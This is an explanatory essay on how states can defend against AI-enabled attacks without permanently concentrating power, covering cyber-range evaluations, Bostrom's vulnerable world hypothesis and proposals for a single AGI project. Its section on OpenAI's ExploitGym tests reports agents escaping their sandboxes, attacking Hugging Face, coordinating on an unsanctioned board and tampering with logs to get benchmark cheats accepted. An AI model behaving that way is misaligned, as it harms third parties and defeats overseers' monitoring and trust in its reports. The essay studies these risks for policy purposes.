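# Defending against AI-enabled attacks without a permanent concentration of state power

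## The attacks to be withstood and the powers a state might use

Defence against AI-enabled attacks is the effort to prevent, stop and recover from attacks that artificial intelligence makes possible, cheaper or larger. It became urgent for governments in the mid-2020s, as language models, the systems behind chatbots, turned into agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running software and reading the results. An agent that can find security flaws in a company's network to fix them can also exploit them. Lower costs put attacks within reach of people who could not have mounted them before, and governments have begun to ask what new powers they need in response. This is a question of political theory as much as computer security, because a power strong enough to stop such attacks could outlast them and be used by whoever holds it for their own ends.

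An attack counts as AI-enabled whether a person directs it or an AI agent carries it out without being told to, and the method need not be new. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors while leaving their goals much the same. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit that view. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, so that the model plans a step, checks the result and tries again. These attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploited old weaknesses and used tools that gave attackers nothing an ordinary criminal could not already get.

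### Who or what attacks

AI extends the reach of criminals and terrorists most, since they have the least skill and money of their own. Hostile states already have both, and use AI to do more with the staff they have. In September 2025 the US company Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes this as possibly the first large cyberattack to run with little human involvement. The NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the agency expects Russia, China or other hostile states to be behind them.

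AI agents that attack without being ordered to are the newest and strangest source of attacks. Such an agent may break into a system without intending harm, because the system blocks a task its owner assigned.

The three sources call for different responses. A government can threaten a hostile state with retaliation and a criminal with prison, but neither threat deters an AI agent pursuing a test score. The company running the agent is best placed to stop it, but may not know that anything is wrong. In the first days of an attack, officials often cannot tell which source they face. When an attack disrupted online services at the UK's benefits department in November 2026, the prime minister told a parliamentary committee within days that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government had named neither the attacker nor the tools, according to IBTimes UK.

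### How real the threat is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished 6 times in 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times in 10. However, the range was an easy target because nobody defended it and a model faced no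 penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI partly answered that objection with a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The agents had to work out for themselves how to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

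Those figures should be discounted somewhat because the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which in public versions are meant to block such requests. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal services more directly than the designers intended. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders. The result shows that a current model can break into a carefully built but unwatched network for a few hundred dollars. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he sees no proof that they could evade a capable security team.

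This is more worrying than a single test would suggest, because models' hacking ability is growing quickly and spreading to models that anyone can download. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend. The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks, because only six in AISI's suite would take a human eight hours or more. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a customer. Anyone may download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Haigh estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects them to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

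The clearest case so far of agents acting without orders occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, inside closed environments called sandboxes. By OpenAI's account, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages they could reach. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, based on Hugging Face's report, dates the first recovered action to 9 July, the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end to 13 July, when the company cut off access. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in that time.

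No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), said they were searching the company's datasets for answers to the benchmark. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents coordinating the hack on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. He writes that they had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours and spent the following days trying to make its scoring program accept their cheats, partly by tampering with logs. It matters that OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, but they still chose to attack a real company as a means to an end,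 and they kept at it for days.

The evidence for biology is thinner. The main experiment is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. On the primary measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the workflow, against 6.6% of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle what a trained biologist might do with a model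 from late 2026.

### Resilience

Resilience is the ability of a society to avoid, withstand and recover from an attack. A hospital that can run on paper for a week has some resilience, as does a city with a second water source. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that no country should rely on prevention alone. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that in complex systems with tightly connected parts and little slack, some failures will combine in ways that no designer foresaw. Jackson thinks that adding fast, unpredictable agents to such systems makes AI accidents a normal part of life. His argument is mainly about accidents, but it also applies to attacks. A society that recovers quickly can tolerate some attacks, so it has less reason to give its officials the means of preventing every one.

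There is disagreement about how much backup systems and recovery efforts would help. A second water source does nothing against a pathogen, and some attacks may do their damage before any recovery can start.

### The powers a state could take

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments need to know well before a crisis who will act and with what authority. The powers a state might use range from mild to severe, and the best way to distinguish them is by what each would let an official do to someone who objects.

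1. Advice and funding. The NCSC tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, to take services off the internet if they have no need to be there, and to retire old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Haigh concedes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of this is new, which suggests how often people ignore it. They are free to. The most an official can do is withhold a grant.

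2. Mandatory security standards. The same measures become law for, say, hospitals and power companies. An official can inspect an owner who refuses, fine him and in the end forbid him to operate. The owner knows which rule he has broken and can contest the penalty in court.

3. Compelled reporting. Companies must tell the government about intrusions, or about dangerous behaviour in their models. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and counted 80 as nationally significant, by ITPro's account; it can hardly help with an attack that it never hears of. An official can demand records that a firm would rather keep private, and punish silence or lies.

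4. Control over who may use a model. Small Wars Journal carries a proposal for tiers of access, in which users of the most dangerous models would undergo background investigations, psychological screening and continuous monitoring for troubles such as bankruptcy or arrest. Here an official can deny a tool to a named person who has done nothing wrong, on a prediction of what that person might do. The power is weak against open-weight models, which anyone turned away can download.

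5. Shutdown orders. The government orders a company to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI system, a power that several current bills would create or extend. The official can close a product to all its users in hours, quite possibly before a judge has heard the company's side. The cost also falls on customers who were never party to the dispute, among them defenders who use the same model to find and repair flaws.

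6. General surveillance. The state watches communications, purchases or computer use across the whole population, without prior suspicion of anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a civilisation might need something like this if mass destruction became easy enough. Someone who objects cannot opt out and may never learn what officials hold on him. They, on the other hand, can learn who the objectors are.

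7. AI-run police or armed forces. Machines take over the work of guarding, arresting and fighting. An official can then use force against an objector without first finding a human officer willing to do it.

As the state's powers become more intrusive, a person who objects loses, in turn, the ability to ignore the advice, to appeal, to use a different product and to stay unnoticed, and finally the hope that whoever receives the order will refuse it. But intrusiveness is only a rough guide to danger, because a shutdown order that lapses after a week might do less lasting harm than a reporting duty that builds up a permanent file on every researcher in a field.

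A pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a hint of where pressure for stronger state powers will come from. They rated government capabilities against a library of imagined AI crises. The capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing hardware, models, their deployment and infrastructure. Much of this containment would take the legal form of shutdown orders. They had rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are tentative, as they acknowledge.

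### Power concentration, and a case

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for everyone without needing others' consent or cooperation. A state can be large and capable without concentrating power in this way. A government may tax heavily, employ millions and run an excellent cyber agency while its leaders still depend on legislators to pass budgets, judges to uphold orders, and civil servants and soldiers to carry them out. Concentration depends on how many people must cooperate before the state can act, so power can be far more concentrated in a small, poor state run by one family than in a rich democracy. AISI's testing adds to what the British state knows and can do, but it doesn't let ministers bypass Parliament. Automating a police force might save money and shrink the payroll, but also concentrate power by removing thousands of people who could have refused orders.

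Mengesha and colleagues list power concentration among the four most serious classes of AI threat, along with cyberattack, biological attack and loss of control over AI itself. They provisionally rated existing institutions as better able to improvise against cyber and biological attacks than against the other two. If those ratings are right, a government that responds to a cyberattack by concentrating power would trade a danger it is fairly well equipped to handle for one it is not.

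An invented case shows how the choice might arise. Hospitals in several cities lose their patient records, laboratory results and drug-dispensing systems within an hour of each other. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances drive to the next town. Technicians find signs that an AI agent did much of the work, but for four days nobody knows whose agent it was. It could belong to a gang that has not yet asked for a ransom, or to a hostile state testing a weapon. It could also have escaped from a company's test without the company noticing. This last possibility is plausible, since OpenAI (2026) published its statement on the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

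During those four days, ministers could order hospitals to disconnect from the internet, demand logs from every AI company, suspend the most capable models or start scanning all domestic traffic. Any of these measures might shorten the attack, but all of them would mainly affect people who had no part in it. Suspending the models might also deprive hospital technicians of the tool they are using to restore their systems. Ministers would have to choose before they knew which kind of attacker they faced, and whatever they set up would still be in place after the four days were over.

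A state may need strong powers to stop an attack that a small group, or an AI agent acting without instructions, has become able to launch. But taking those powers may leave a few officials with control that nobody can later remove.

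## The argument that defence requires concentrated power

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the fullest case that a civilisation might need such powers to survive its own inventions. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

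In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and that governments would respond with police raids, paid informers and execution on the spot.

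### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three parts:

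- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

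A world in this condition could be vulnerable in four ways. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as the easy nuclear bomb, destruction becomes easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to cause it. In Type-2a, a technology gives powerful actors a strong incentive to do enormous damage. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for instance, either superpower might have expected to escape retaliation by striking first. In Type-2b, many actors each do slight damage for private gain, as people would by burning fuel if greenhouse gases had several times their actual effect. In Type-0, well-coordinated, responsible people have the bad luck to choose a technology with a hidden and fatal flaw.

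AI-enabled attacks by small groups would be a Type-1 vulnerability if they were severe enough. A nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that takes the same team a year would qualify if one release could kill billions. Breaking into a simulated company network, as the Astra models did, takes few resources but is not nearly destructive enough.

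Bostrom needs several further steps to get from the hypothesis to surveillance, and he takes them at different points in the paper. Put together, they are:

1. If technological development continues, some discovery will eventually let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. In any large population a few people will want to do so, and the prospect of punishment will not stop them.
3. Milder measures cannot stop them all. Secrets leak or other scientists rediscover them, the materials may already be everywhere, and no campaign to improve human motives will reach every last person.
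4. Only a state that watches people closely enough to intercept their preparations can stop them, and only strong global governance can make every state do it.
5. Such a system takes years to build, while the warning may last only days or hours, so it has to exist before anyone sees the danger.

If all five hold, states have a reason to build the system in advance. Bostrom suggests they might keep it on standby and use only a fraction of its capacity until a threat appears.

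Bostrom describes what full use could look like in a deliberately Orwellian sketch called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, states could monitor the entire world population for less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices without a detailed costing. Bostrom also expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

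Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people bland and guarded, and that a world government, once captured, might never permit an alternative. In a footnote he imagines rulers who have an AI police force, no longer need their populations, and kill a large share of them. He says almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers. He claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason in favour of surveillance and world government, and does not judge whether they would be worth having overall.

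### The arithmetic of many attackers

If nothing else changes, the expected number of successful attacks rises in proportion to the number of actors able to mount them. Let *n* be the number of actors able to mount a given kind of attack, *p* the chance that each of them attempts it in a given year, *c* the share of attempts that the state prevents, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody prevents it. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is *np*(1 − *c*)*s*. If the actors behave independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)*s*)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*(1 − *c*)*s*) when *p*(1 − *c*)*s* is small.

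In the table below, each actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making an attempt in any year. The figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chance.

| Capable actors (*n*) | Attempts prevented (*c*) | Success rate of the rest (*s*) | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 100% | 10 | over 99.99% |
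| 1,000,000 | 90% | 100% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 100% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.1 | about 10% |

Suppose 10,000 specialists have the ability to carry out an attack, and the chance that one succeeds is about 10% a year. If AI gave a million people the same ability, a successful attack would become almost certain in any one year, even if nobody had become more malicious. The state would have to prevent 99% of attempts just to return to the old risk, which amounts to 63% over a decade. Reducing the risk for the whole decade to 10% would require preventing 99.9% of attempts.

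Bostrom's own estimates imply a stricter requirement. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the undeterrable group, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If all of them had the means and each made one attempt in a year, the authorities could let through only about one attempt in 80,000 to keep the chance of any succeeding near 10%. This is why he calls for more reliable policing than any state has ever achieved.

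But the table supports other methods as much as it supports surveillance, because lowering *s* reduces the risk just as raising *c* does. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the risk is the same as if the police had stopped 99% of them in advance. Combining 90% prevention with a 10% success rate also gives the same risk as 99% prevention alone. To raise *c*, officials generally have to find out what people are planning, whereas the owners of the targets can lower *s* themselves, for instance by repairing software or filtering the air in buildings.

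The formula also helps to explain Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. If the expected number of successful attacks is ten, halving it still leaves the chance of at least one above 99%. Bostrom himself reasons from uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Nobody can know this before the technology exists, and the number could be one or several hundred. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one order, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide.

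The assumption that actors behave independently is doubtful. Bostrom himself notes that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. A single leaked model or published flaw could also arm thousands of people on the same day. AI agents are even less independent. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack, and a million copies of one model may all attack or all refrain. Suppose the average stays at ten attacks a year, but one year in ten has a hundred attacks and the others have none. The chance of any attack in a given year drops to 10%, but when attacks do come, defenders must cope with a hundred at once. Prevention can fail in clusters too. A central monitoring system that stops 99% of attempts on average may do so by stopping every attempt until it breaks down.

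### How well the premises hold

The premise that a black ball exists is the hardest to assess. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that, even without extraordinary policing, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. He believed something like this for most of his life but now doubts it, and he complains that many technologists take it for granted. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Fire would seem impossible there until somebody learned enough chemistry to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example makes it hard to infer safety from the fact that nobody has yet found an easy way to cause ruin.

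He also concludes that the danger of an invention depends on what surrounds it, which counts against Bostrom. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and fire-resistant materials, and a virus causes a pandemic only if immune systems are unprepared for it. A black ball might therefore be black only until defences catch up. Bostrom accepts part of this and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but he replies that in some fields attack may keep the advantage however far technology advances.

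A further reply is that a society must be able to withstand every cheap weapon that someone might design, and needs time to install each defence. This seems right for pathogens, because buildings and hospitals change slowly. The argument is weaker for software, since a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, although many owners will delay installing it.

Some critics think that Bostrom lumps together people who want mass harm for different reasons and call for different responses. Terrorists who use violence to win something can sometimes be bought off, deterred or drawn into politics. People who want destruction for its own sake cannot, but there are far fewer of them, and they may be less competent. Terrible attacks also seem to have been feasible for decades and have mostly not happened, so either the attacks are harder, the would-be attackers less competent, or existing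 defences better than they appear. Against this, Bostrom points to al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

The critics are probably right about the past, when becoming dangerous took years of training, which screened out most reckless or unstable people. Capable AI weakens that screen. It also adds actors, such as OpenAI's agents, whose motives nobody can estimate from human behaviour. *p* could therefore be high even if few people are malicious.

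For many kinds of attack, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that milder measures would fail. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that states can control one scarce ingredient without watching everyone. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude bomb alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Few people have it, and no group outside a government is known to have ever possessed a bomb. Bostrom himself suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. He cautions that such measures cover only some scenarios. For AI, the scarce ingredient might be the large stock of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. But once someone publishes a capable open-weight model, others can run it on far less hardware, so controls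 on training can no longer prevent its use.

Even total surveillance of people might miss attacks by AI agents. Bostrom argues that authorities who can see every keyboard and screen do not need to break encryption, but this applies only when a person is typing. Nobody typed the commands that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, so a camera around each employee's neck would have recorded very little. States would also have to monitor data centres and software, and watching people may then add too little protection to justify it.

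A surveillance state might also be a catastrophe of the kind it is meant to prevent. Those who run it could turn it on their opponents, and if they succeeded, it might be impossible to remove them. If the chance of this were only 1% a year, it would be about 40% over fifty years. The 1% is as much a guess as the 1 in 100,000 above, but any comparison that counts the attacks prevented must also count this risk. Society can recover from some attacks, but not from a permanent tyranny. Strong states may also make the world more dangerous in other ways. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could well make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse.

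Bostrom's best answer is that a monitoring system built carefully in a calm period might lower the risk of totalitarianism, if it forestalled a cruder one that frightened people would otherwise build in a crisis. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a serious point, and it also applies to less extreme powers, since officials who have no plan before an attack will improvise one during it. But it supports drafting rules and limits in advance more than it supports building the monitoring system. Officials could start a standby system with just an order, and Bostrom admits that its existence may make oppression more likely.

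Nielsen calls surveillance on this scale an extreme solution, best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He still wants researchers to try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He is hopeful because past systems had little outside oversight or competition, so designers have barely explored the alternatives, and because Apple has done people surprisingly little harm despite knowing more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. But Apple cannot arrest anyone and its customers can leave, so its record may be better evidence of how companies without police powers behave than of what a state would do with the same data. Nielsen offers no design, and he is uneasy that technical fixes of every sort move power to the people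 who understand the technology.

### One project for the most capable AI

A government might instead try to keep *n* small by preventing a million people from getting access to a dangerous model, rather than watching them once they have it. At the extreme, it would place the most advanced AI development in a single state-controlled project. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

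The security argument for concentrating control of AI that can invent weapons is that every company training it has servers that thieves can break into and staff whom spies can recruit. If a single company released its model's weights publicly, it would also undo everyone else's precautions. Such an AI may find many cheap weapons, and guarding the ingredients of each could take more policing than guarding the AI itself. Someone must also find and stop unapproved projects, and may need better AI than theirs to do so.

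Others argue from democratic legitimacy. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, points out that a company whose AI could improve itself might turn a small advantage into a lead that nobody could close. The private market could then concentrate power too, but in a company that doesn't answer to the people as a democratic state does. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he has long thought AGI might be better as a government project. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), opposes bailing out the owners. Their argument is about who owns AI and doesn't by itself require a single project, since a state could own several and let them compete.

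The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a poor model for a single AI project, though it is the usual one. The Trump White House has linked its own AI initiative, the Genesis Mission, to it. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes, the US government started the bomb programme, oversaw it and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze, in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a column published in Arabic, writes that the main figures in AI today are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. A single AI project would also have to absorb working companies and decide what to do about their customers.

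The US government has so far left the companies separate. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), they have agreed with the president to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and several have promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion worth of computing.

The most careful comparison comes from the research organisation Forethought, whose *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) covers racing, security and power.

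A merger would end most of the racing that tempts Western companies to neglect safety. Forethought thinks this gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and because competition leads them to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on competition with China is unclear. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the technology, or blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic.

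A single project has fewer systems to secure and can expect more help from the government. But it is also a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps earlier, and a large enough project might have more staff and buildings to guard than all the companies it replaced. Forethought concludes that merging the companies into one project is more likely to keep models from ordinary thieves than from China, which is highly capable and would have the strongest motive to steal them. Protection from ordinary thieves is a real advantage of a single project, because they matter a great deal for attacks by small groups.

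Forethought finds that the greatest drawback of merging AI projects into one is the concentration of power. A merger would remove the rivals who have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would fall further behind those inside. It would also grow closer to the government, since it would not have to compete with other projects for the president's attention.

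Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because of the risk from concentrated power, but it stresses that it is very unsure. It would change its mind if only a single project could achieve adequate security, if regulating several companies proved hopeless, or if somebody designed reliable checks on a single project. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%, and readers who put it much higher could reasonably favour a merger.

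The Hugging Face attack, which came after this analysis, provides evidence for both sides. A leading company failed to contain its own agents, which makes it harder to trust several companies to do so under regulation. But a state project would face the same technical problem and might be less willing to let outsiders find out what went wrong. OpenAI admitted independent investigators, and a classified laboratory might well have refused them entry.

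A Western project would also do less to reduce *n* than its supporters hope. It would not control models that people have already downloaded, or those that developers elsewhere publish. If open-weight models match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, as the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects, a merger completed in 2028 would come too late to restrict that ability. To keep later and more dangerous models scarce, the project's sponsors would have to stop others from training them, which would require monitoring large stocks of chips around the world. The second argument for concentration therefore also depends on surveillance, though of far fewer places than Bostrom had in mind.

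Forethought disagrees with the view that a merger will happen anyway and that the only sensible course is to plan for a good one. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but a second project can still be profitable as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. A government that wants influence can use contracts and partnerships. If one company starts to get far ahead, regulators could make it sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage, but it would also put capable models in more hands, which conflicts with the aim of keeping *n* small.

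### Widening control over a few systems

Some people accept the security case for having few AI systems but argue that control of them could still be widely shared. A legislature could vote on the goals of a state-run AI, or the AI could consult digital stand-ins for the voters. Bostrom suggests a similar approach to surveillance, which he calls structured transparency. The system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision. In one version, software removes identities from suspicious footage and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

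The most developed proposal for AGI is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers this model to the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. The project would have at least a short monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* values the monopoly mainly because it would give the project time to pause, and even a few months could help. It also aims to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. This matters because the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. A version of the same note, *thoughts on agi and world government*, argues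 that a private company is the least likely to become one.

The proposal gives other countries less power than it may seem to. Votes would be proportional to ownership, and the United States would hold 52%, so its partners could block it only on decisions that required more than a simple majority. The *Forethought series* on the plan acknowledges that the partners would have a real say in relatively few decisions and that the United States would run the project from day to day. This arrangement makes the United States more likely to agree, but it offers weaker protection against American officials.

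Checks inside a project have a similar weakness. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, a risk team separate from the managers it monitors, and a prepared response to an internal power grab. These would help against carelessness and perhaps against a lone conspirator. But if the project's leaders wanted to seize control, the auditors would be working for the people they had to stop. Forethought objects that all such arrangements are policies, which a powerful project can later abandon, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive.

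Wider control is most credible when the partners can physically stop the system. If American staff ran every machine on American soil, the United States could ignore the other members' votes. The Intelsat plan would also divide control of the computing hardware and the model's parameters, which would give the partners something to withhold, at least until the leading country rebuilt the missing parts.

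## How defensive power could become permanent

Officials may abuse strong defensive powers, and those powers may also leave control in fewer hands or become impossible to take back. Each of these problems can occur without the others, although discussions of AI often treat them as one danger. A safeguard against one may do little about the rest.

### Abuse, concentration and permanence

Officials abuse a power when they use it for something other than the purpose that justified it. The Moscow metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a modern way to pay fares. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for protesting.

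An extreme concentration of power can be brief. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, points out that the Khmer Rouge had almost unlimited power over Cambodia and murdered about a quarter of its people, but ruled for only four years. A Vietnamese invasion removed them.

Defensive power can become permanent without a dictator. The American company Flock Safety has cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include police forces, businesses and residents' associations. Sania and colleagues find that this range of customers makes the network harder to dismantle, because no single body can decide to end it. Dividing a power among many holders may therefore not be enough to make it safe.

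In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when a small group gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment is the hardest of these conditions to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

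A government's hold on power can end in only a few ways. The people who carry out its orders can refuse, opponents can organise, and citizens can vote it out or withhold their work and taxes. Rival states can apply pressure, and rulers eventually die. For a defensive power to become permanent, AI would have to weaken most of these limits.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents needs clerks to compile the list, police to make the arrests, jailers to hold the prisoners, and soldiers in case a crowd gathers. Any of them can refuse, and many can resist in less risky ways, such as losing a file or calling a journalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them. Refusal also spreads, because a soldier ordered to surround parliament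 has good reason to stay in barracks if he expects the rest of his regiment to stay there.

In 1962 a single Soviet naval officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded the captain of his submarine, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could leave room for this kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

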